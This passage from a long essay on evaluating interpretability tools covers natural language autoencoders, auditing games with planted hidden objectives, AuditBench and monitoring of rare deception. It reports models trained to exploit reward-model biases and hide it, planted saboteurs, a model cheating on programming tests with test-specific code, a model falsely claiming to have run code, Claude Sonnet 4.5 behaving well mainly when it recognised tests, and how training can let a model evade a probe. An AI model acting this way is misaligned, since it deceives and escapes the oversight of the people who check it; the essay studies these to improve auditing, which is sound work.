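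The study doesn't show how a larger NLA would behave. Qwen2.5-7B is a fairly old model, and Zhang and Turner trained on 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's released settings. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims than theirs, though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. A more capable verbaliser might be harder to push into making consistently false claims, or it might be better at making them. The Qwen experiment is still a counterexample to the idea that a high FVE guarantees true descriptions.

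Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, drew the same conclusion. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. He took this mostly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

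The errors so far are about the text, so anyone can check them by reading it. Auditors care more about claims about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, replacing the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the score. Changing the state and watching the model's behaviour could show which claim was right.

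The deletion experiment does not answer this objection, because all the deleted claims were about the text. The experiment with rewards and penalties comes closer, since editing a claim about the reward changed the model's answers as predicted. Šekrst and Geld point out that even there, the state might represent the instructions rather than a belief. But the claim could have failed this test, which did not depend on the reconstruction score.

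### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues blame part of the problem on the reward, which depends on a single best guess at the activation. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that rules out the last two is informative, but it doesn't reduce the average error. The remaining two point in opposite directions, so a guess of (1, 0) has a squared error of either 0 or 4, which averages 2, the same as without the description. The verbaliser therefore gets no extra reward for the information.

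Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can now use the same description to determine which is the original activation. On the three open models, Flow-NLA's descriptions had a smaller share of unsupported or contradicted claims than those from ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues had trained themselves.

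| Model | Ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for prediction. This is an improvement, but most claims were still wrong, and the new reward does not measure whether they are true either.

A more direct fix is to reward the verbaliser for accuracy. In the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, the reward included the share of names and numbers in each description that also appeared in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12 to 42 per cent while the FVE barely changed, so an NLA can apparently become more accurate without becoming worse at reconstruction. But this reward only checks claims about the text. An NLA that describes the text correctly but gives a made-up account of the model's reasoning might be more misleading than one with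 obvious mistakes, because people would have more reason to believe it.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, compares the usual reconstructor with an independent one, which was not trained alongside the verbaliser and so had less chance to learn conventions specific to it. Dingeto also checks individual claims against probes of the same activation, and proposes training the model itself so that probes can read it more easily. This training would make more claims checkable, but the checks would have the same weaknesses as probes, and the training might make the model worse at predicting text.

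### How much Anthropic relies on these tools

When Anthropic released the method, it wrote that it reads descriptions for their themes rather than single claims, and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is least useful where people need it most. Researchers can confirm a suspicion about training data by searching the data, but they have no comparable record of a deceptive model's intentions. The objection is strong but slightly overstated, because a claim about a hidden intention can still imply testable predictions about behaviour.

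Another limitation was the amount of computation NLAs required. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about 5 million tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

By December, Anthropic was relying more on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts, but has moved towards research that should help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only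 its written reasoning may miss more. The team also has to investigate actual misbehaviour, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This level of trust is sensible given the evidence. A monitor can be useful even when many of its details are wrong, as long as people investigate what it flags. The absence of a flag is not reassuring, though, because in the blackmail evaluation the NLA missed a suspicion that the model had put in writing.

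## Testing interpretability on systems whose workings are known

Interpretability researchers can partly get around the lack of ground truth by studying systems that somebody understands. They can use a machine that engineers designed, build a network around a known program, or train a secret into a language model and see whether other researchers can find it. Like LIGO's planted signals, these tests only show whether a method can find the kind of thing that someone put in.

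### A microprocessor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers know how this chip works at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using circuits such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers). Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was slow, so they studied only the games starting up.

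Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording similarly removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Each transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two binary digits, which one game may need at start-up when another doesn't. Calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading, and testing a fourth game would probably change which transistors fall into this last group.

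The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched on much more often when the last pixel drawn on the screen had a certain brightness, although the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Knowing about these signals doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

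Jonas and Kording already had complete data from the chip, so more data would not have helped. Part of the problem was that a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. The methods also dealt with single transistors or with averages over a region, whereas engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates and gates form adders.

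Switching off a feature of a sparse autoencoder, as interpretability researchers do, is similar to removing a transistor. The measurement is sound, since the game does fail to start, but it is a mistake to infer a part's function from the effect of removing it. Jonas and Kording also set a high standard, because they wanted the kind of understanding an engineering student has. Someone who only needed to know which transistors Donkey Kong requires to start could rely on their list.

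### Networks built around a known program

A chip differs from a neural network in many ways, so some researchers build networks with known workings instead. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a tool that converts a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and layers that process each position separately. One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it works like this:

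| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the resulting network, one processing layer computes the middle row, and the next attention layer averages those values to get the bottom row. An interpretability method that attributes either step to another layer is wrong.

Such networks are unusually easy to read, because each variable in the program gets its own direction in the activations and most of the weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to create more realistic test cases by training ordinary-looking networks to follow known programs. During training, they ran a network on two inputs and copied the activation of one part from the second run into the first. They did the same with the matching variable in the program, and trained the network to give the same output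 as the program. If the inputs are "xacx" and "aaaa", copying the middle row from the second run sets all its values to 0, so the program outputs 0 at every position. A network that follows the program should do the same, even though its input still contains two x's.

After this training, parts of the network that had no role in the program still affected the output, so Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped the activations of those parts. They made 86 small networks this way and used 16 of them to compare five methods of finding the parts of a network that perform a task. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly did better than subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, using circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

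The new ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. The gradients were very small in these networks, possibly because the researchers had trained the networks until they scored 100 per cent. Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method fails on such simple networks, it will not give faithful results on large language models. But a method that failed because of the tiny gradients might work better on a network with normal ones.

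Researchers who want a realistic network with a known algorithm face a dilemma. If they train it in the usual way, it may not learn the algorithm they expect, just as the network trained on modular addition used rotations instead of carrying digits. If they force it to use a particular algorithm, it may not resemble networks trained without that constraint. The InterpBench networks have much more natural weights than those made with Tracr, but each still performs only one small task. They also have too few features for a test of sparse autoencoders to mean much, so Gupta and colleagues didn't use them for that.

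### The auditing game

Nobody can fully describe how a large language model works, but researchers can plant one known objective in it and leave the rest alone. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic did this, then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, an exercise they called an auditing game.

The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. If a reward model has a bias, the language model may learn to exploit it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. First, the language model learned from text that included invented documents about a fake University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and marking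 down advice to see a doctor. Then the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover both the odd behaviour and the reason for it.

Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send the model prompts. A person who knows the answer can't play the game again, and expert auditors are scarce, so Anthropic then developed agents, which are language models that use tools to investigate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. When the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. They had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

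These agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other data. The successful SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating training documents, which would be of little use if no such documents existed.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA on generic text only. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that linked it to "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them, and it did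 not reliably help. However, the NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

This is good evidence that the NLA could detect something the SAE missed. But the test was easier than a real audit, because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to guess which layer to use or train several NLAs.

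The low success rate also means that an auditor who finds nothing has learned very little. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit detects 15 per cent of such objectives without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden objective is still

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 0.46

Tests also need models with nothing planted in them, to measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two such models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms.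 An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both.

### Many planted behaviours

A method that finds one planted objective may miss others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. It planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. It also used two methods of training the models not to confess, one stronger than the other. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

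An agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run it could chat with the model, and at the end of the run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
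| A helper that has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that forces the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools only needed control of the model's input and the start of its output. Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly less successful. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, although they did help the agent detect opposition to AI regulation. In the easiest version of the model with that behaviour, the agent found it in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 of 16 without one.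 Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16 each.

A tool can score low even when it finds something. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. When agents could have the model continue raw text, without the helper, they ignored the option in two thirds of the runs. The benchmark therefore measures a tool and an agent together, and a better agent might change the ranking. The scoring is also lenient, because in a real investigation an auditor would not know which of the ten guesses was right.

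Researchers also need to check that the planting worked. If a model doesn't have the behaviour, an auditor who fails to find it has made no mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the original did. They also made versions from a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used preset criteria to screen these for how clearly they showed the behaviour, and kept seven for their own experiments. LIGO's analysts had a similar problem when the people who planted the Big Dog signal got its details wrong.

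### Traces of the planting

Some of the AuditBench tools may have succeeded by getting models to reproduce their training material. The tool that had models continue raw text worked best on models that had learned from documents, finding the behaviour in over 80 per cent of runs. Another model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, presumably like those in its training conversations. A model that developed the same behaviour by accident might have no such material to reproduce.

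Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that planting a behavior or belief in a model can leave very obvious traces. They studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow subjects such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on the same random web text, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the difference for each of the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, so there was no obvious reason for the difference to reveal the subject.

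The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers magnified it and added it to the activations of a model trained on false baking facts, then asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a "Cake Baking Method". An agent that saw such results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the activations.

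Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them all slightly better by constantly shifting its activations towards baking. When they reversed the shift in three models to test this, all three got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. An unwanted habit that arises during broad training may therefore be much harder to find than a planted one.

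Adding unrelated text to the training data can reduce the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten training documents made a clear difference. With equal numbers of each, the agents could on average name at best the general subject, not the details. However, the models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially the smallest Llama model. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behaviour, but warn that planted and natural behaviour may differ in other ways they haven't found.

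This may partly explain the results of AuditBench. Half of the conversations used to train its models were ordinary, while all the documents were about the model with the planted behaviour. The models trained on conversations were harder to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour developed by itself. If so, a tool's success on AuditBench may not carry over to natural behaviour, while failure is stronger evidence against the tool. Failure counts somewhat less against SAEs, because the ones tested were trained on the original Llama model and might lack features for behaviours planted later.

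### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours will also help with natural ones. Researchers can test this on natural behaviours already found by another method. The NLA succeeded with one natural behaviour when it helped Anthropic explain why Claude was answering in Russian, but one case isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

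Kane and colleagues tested their method on two natural behaviours. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small, random fraction of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly. They measure

score when a fraction of the numbers can change / score when all of them can change

One of the natural behaviours was that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Other researchers had discovered this by searching a very large number of prompts, and they found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5 per cent of the numbers change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

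This result fits their explanation, but developers usually train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, so those behaviours might be harder to teach anyway. Their other test avoids this problem by comparing different models on the same behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several exchanges with a user, while two models of similar size do not. When at most a quarter of each model's numbers could change, Gemma learned to express nearly as much distress as when all of them could, but the other two models did not.

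An auditor can use the method without knowing which prompts trigger a behaviour, but still has to suspect the behaviour to write the examples. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Their evidence that a behaviour is absent is weaker than their evidence that one is present, because a search that finds no prompts that trigger it may have missed them.

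## Where interpretability differs from the older instruments

Regnault relied on the principle that a real property has a single value. A neural network may not have a single correct explanation, so researchers can't assume that one of two conflicting explanations is wrong.

### One network, several explanations

A toy network shows how this can happen. Its two inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and it computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is 1. It has four units, u₁ to u₄, and outputs "true" when u₁ − 2u₂ + u₃ + u₄ is more than ½.

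| a | b | u₁ = a + b | u₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) | u₃ = max(0, a − b) | u₄ = max(0, b − a) | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | True |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

Deleting u₃ and u₄ leaves units that still compute XOR, by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both. Deleting u₁ and u₂ instead leaves units that compute it by checking whether only a or only b is 1. Both explanations reproduce every answer, but they rely on different units and logic.

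Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives like these in a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network was small enough to test every circuit, meaning every subset of its units and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They also started from two algorithms and searched for activations that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithms' steps should. Both algorithms passed this test, with 159 ways of matching them to the network.

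The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The number fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once. Large models use the same units for many tasks, so they might have fewer interpretations per task than their size suggests, but nobody can count those interpretations.

More interventions can rule out some explanations. Removing only u₂ from the toy network makes it wrongly answer "true" when both inputs are 1. The "only a or only b" explanation ignores u₂, so it incorrectly predicts no change. The "at least one but not both" explanation depends on u₁, but removing only u₁ changes none of the answers. Neither explanation describes the whole network, which does the calculation twice. In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination and recommend more targeted interventions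 to deal with it.

Something similar happens in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. They searched for a circuit that could do this by itself, then for a second one, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Both did the task perfectly but shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections they used between them.

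This doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. A search that can pick about 1,200 of some 32,500 connections has many combinations to choose from, so it may have assembled a working circuit rather than found one. When Chen and colleagues removed one circuit from the model, 93 per cent of the other remained, but accuracy fell to 46 per cent, no better than guessing between the two names. Unless the few shared connections were essential, the other circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

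Circuits with different parts can also compute the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99 per cent of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two mechanisms. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from several equally defensible analyses and found that they were not interchangeable, so researchers have to check in each case whether different circuits compute the same thing.

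The number of explanations may also depend on how sure a model is of its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba before answering "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question often made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. The same was true in 4 of the 13 cases where the model had been surer. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less sure and surer after seeing some of the results, so this is only suggestive.

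### How flexible an interpretation can be

An interpretation works like the function f that turns the height of the mercury into a temperature. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that if f can be as complicated as researchers like, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it by some choice of f. Under that match, interventions on the network have exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts.

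The proof's main assumption is that every input produces a different activation. A complex enough f can then recover the input from the activation and assign whatever value the algorithm needs, so f does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used another neural network as f to match an algorithm for the task with the names to language models with random weights. The match predicted the effects of interventions with 100 per cent accuracy, although such models can't do the task. The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn a suitable f from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs, but the experiment shows that they sometimes can.

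The usual reply is to allow only simple functions. In the same experiment, linear functions came close to a perfect match only after the model had finished training, so a match with a linear function does give some information about the model. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear functions can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. A linear function could also miss something that the model represents in a more complicated way. Thermometer makers also assumed a linear relationship without knowing whether it was correct. Their problem was easier, though, because mercury and alcohol at least put temperatures in the same order. Functions as flexible as the ones in Sutter and colleagues' proof don't even have to preserve order.

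### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks many plans for automating interpretability leave out what makes a thermometer useful. A common proposal is to have people examine parts of networks and write down what they think each part does, then train another network to write similar explanations. Wentworth compares this to having people put a finger in various things and say how hot each one feels, then training a network to predict their answers. A network trained this way would save people some trouble, but it would be much less useful to science than a thermometer.

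A thermometer gives a single number that lets us predict what happens when two objects touch. The one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm up, whatever they are made of. Wentworth thinks most of a thermometer's value comes from the discovery of this regularity rather than from automation.

Wentworth's comparison fits the warm start of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) fairly well, because the NLA learns to imitate Claude's guesses. Later training rewards reconstruction instead, but doesn't require a description to predict anything else. Anthropic's experiment with odd and even numbers came closer to what he wants, because editing the description of a reward changed the model's later answers in the expected direction.

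Thermoscopes and Binet's intelligence scale also first earned trust by agreeing with human judgement. But a thermoscope works by thermal expansion, which doesn't depend on human judgement, so people could later use it to correct their sense of touch. A network trained only to predict what people say would repeat their mistakes. Wentworth's argument is therefore strong against tools trained to imitate explanations, and weaker against tools that start from human judgement but can later correct it.

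In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tries to give interpretability a simple, repeatable number, like a thermometer reading. Wilam measures how strongly each neuron responds to a concept over a specified range of prompts, and expresses the result in units of the neuron's usual variation on ordinary text. A second set of prompts shows how much the number changes by chance. This method should make results easier to compare between studies, but even a perfectly repeatable number might not predict anything about the model's behaviour.

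### Measuring without a theory

Thermodynamics eventually gave temperature a definition that doesn't depend on any particular substance. Interpretability has no comparable theory, only working hypotheses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) discusses several, including linear representation, superposition and universality (the idea that different models learn similar features).

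Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the field also depends on a more basic conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if this conjecture is false. People did eventually understand the network that does modular addition with rotations, which is encouraging, but that network was tiny.

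Regnault managed without a theory of heat, but only within the range he could test. Researchers can likewise test a probe thoroughly on the kinds of text they care about without a theory of neural networks, but they will have little reason to trust it on very different text. Intelligence testing may be a closer precedent than thermometry, since psychologists have made useful predictions for over a century without agreeing on what their tests measure.

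Without a theory, it is also harder to notice when an instrument has broken. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six ways in which common measurements go wrong and still return a plausible number. For example, one measure of how much a component contributes was three times too large in models that perform their normalisation steps in a different order. Another gave misleading results at layers where the model's answer was already settled. Gmelin had the same problem when he recorded −120 °F from a thermometer whose mercury had frozen. Later scientists could rule out his reading because they knew mercury's freezing point, but interpretability researchers rarely know which readings are impossible.

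### Instruments made from the same parts

Agreement between methods is better evidence when their errors are unrelated, but interpretability methods often share data and language models. Probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and NLAs all read the same activations, often on similar texts. Language models write and score the descriptions of SAE features, judge what NLA descriptions mean, and carry out many of the audits that test these tools. If those language models share a bias, several methods can make the same mistake. For example, Anthropic's judge apparently counted conversations about designing evaluations as suspicion of being evaluated. A similar judge could make the same error when labelling SAE features.

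Methods can also share errors that have nothing to do with language models. Méloux and colleagues list studies in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If two such methods agree about a trained model, they may both be responding to patterns in the input text. Researchers could test this by running both methods on a copy of the model with random weights. If the methods agree nearly as much on the copy, their agreement on the trained model is weak evidence about what that model has learned.

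In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) accept that several methods can give the same wrong explanation. They propose counting agreement between methods only if each method first gives consistent results on similar cases. This requirement would screen out SAEs whose features depend heavily on the random seed. It wouldn't have caught the probes that all followed Alice's opinion, and Schuster and Boge agree that consistency alone is not enough.

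Some evidence comes from outside the activations, such as the training examples that explained Claude's answers in Russian. Researchers can also easily change the language model that acts as judge, whereas microscopists could not avoid fixatives until freeze-fracturing was developed. The overlap between methods is therefore easier to reduce than it was for the mesosome, at least when it comes from a shared judge. Overlap from activations is harder to reduce because every method that looks inside the model has to use them.

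### A model that changes

Pure water boils today as it did for Regnault, but AI companies release new models every few months. Researchers have to train a new probe, SAE or NLA for each one and measure its errors. An evaluation can also stop working because the model has changed.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes how a change in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made Anthropic's existing behavioural tests unreliable. The model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time on these tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's interpretability researchers revealed the problem by subtracting a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, which raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8 per cent.

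Using an instrument to train a model can also change what the instrument measures. Suppose a probe reads deception from the first number in an activation, and developers train the model to keep that reading low. The model might become honest, or it might start to carry the same information in the second number, which the probe doesn't read. Training rewards both changes equally because they lower the reading by the same amount. A thermostat in a cold draught causes a similar problem, because the heater runs until the sensor reads 20 °C, by which time the rest of the room is too hot. But training adjusts billions of parameters rather than one heater, so it has many more ways to lower the reading without making the model honest.

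Developers can avoid this by keeping some instruments out of training and using them only as a check. They still have to be careful about what they do when a model fails. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of deceptive models, and the developers respond to each failure by retraining without fixing the cause. Every new model is then deceptive too, and the chance that at least one passes within ten attempts is

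1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Psychologists and teachers face similar problems with coaching and Campbell's law, but they still find tests useful, partly because they replace the questions. Interpretability researchers may need to replace their probes too.

### Rare cases

A clinical thermometer is useful if it is right about most patients. Safety monitoring often concerns extremely rare behaviour, which makes ordinary error rates hard to tolerate. Suppose a model deceives its user in 10 conversations out of a million. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms and 9 correct ones. That may be acceptable if people can read all 1,009 flagged conversations, but any single alarm is probably false.

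Measuring how often the monitor misses deception is harder. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses less than 1 per cent of cases, its developers would have to see it catch all of about 300 real cases, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They are unlikely to have that many real examples of serious deception, so they use lies they have prompted or trained a model to tell, which may be easier to detect.

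Two interpretations that agree on ordinary text may also differ on rare inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical training data for a translation model in which all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. If a neuron makes the Spanish translation masculine, it could represent either "doctor" or "man", and no sentence in the data would show which. In a real example from the paper, researchers had used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but it did not work the same way on ordinary web text.

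LIGO shows that scientists can detect rare events reliably, but its physicists know from general relativity what a black hole merger should look like. Nobody has an equivalent theory of what deception looks like inside a language model.

In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said that Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, at least not before competition leads companies to deploy systems as capable as people.

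### What researchers can do with a network

In other ways, interpretability researchers have an easier job than physicists or biologists had. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Biologists altered their bacteria by fixing them for the microscope, and psychologists can't give someone the same test twice without the person remembering it. Interpretability researchers can copy a network, remove a part, see what happens and go back to the intact copy.

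Ayonrinde and Jaburi are nearly right to call these observations exact and the experiments perfectly reproducible. When Yavuz repeated some measurements with a different number of inputs processed at once, rounding changed the differences between the scores of two answers by up to 0.5. Yavuz could measure this error directly and ignore any interaction too small to distinguish from it.

Interventions that are easy to run can mislead, but researchers can also check them easily. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for cities not used to select the neurons. A further test suggested that these neurons did not store facts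 about capitals, although the first results had made it seem that they did. Yavuz replaced their activations with the values they took on questions about other cities, and the answers barely changed. The neurons were active at nearly the same level for every question, so they probably supplied something the model needs in general, much like the transistors that Donkey Kong needed to start.

Interpretability researchers can also make almost any control they want. They can randomise a network's weights to get one that has learned nothing, whereas microscopists could not obtain a bacterium that certainly had no mesosomes. Méloux and colleagues suggest milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers or using a copy from halfway through training, to find out where a supposed mechanism comes from. Researchers can also plant behaviours in networks or build networks around known programs.

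These advantages help more with finding out what a part of the network does than with finding out what an activation represents.

### Usefulness and truth

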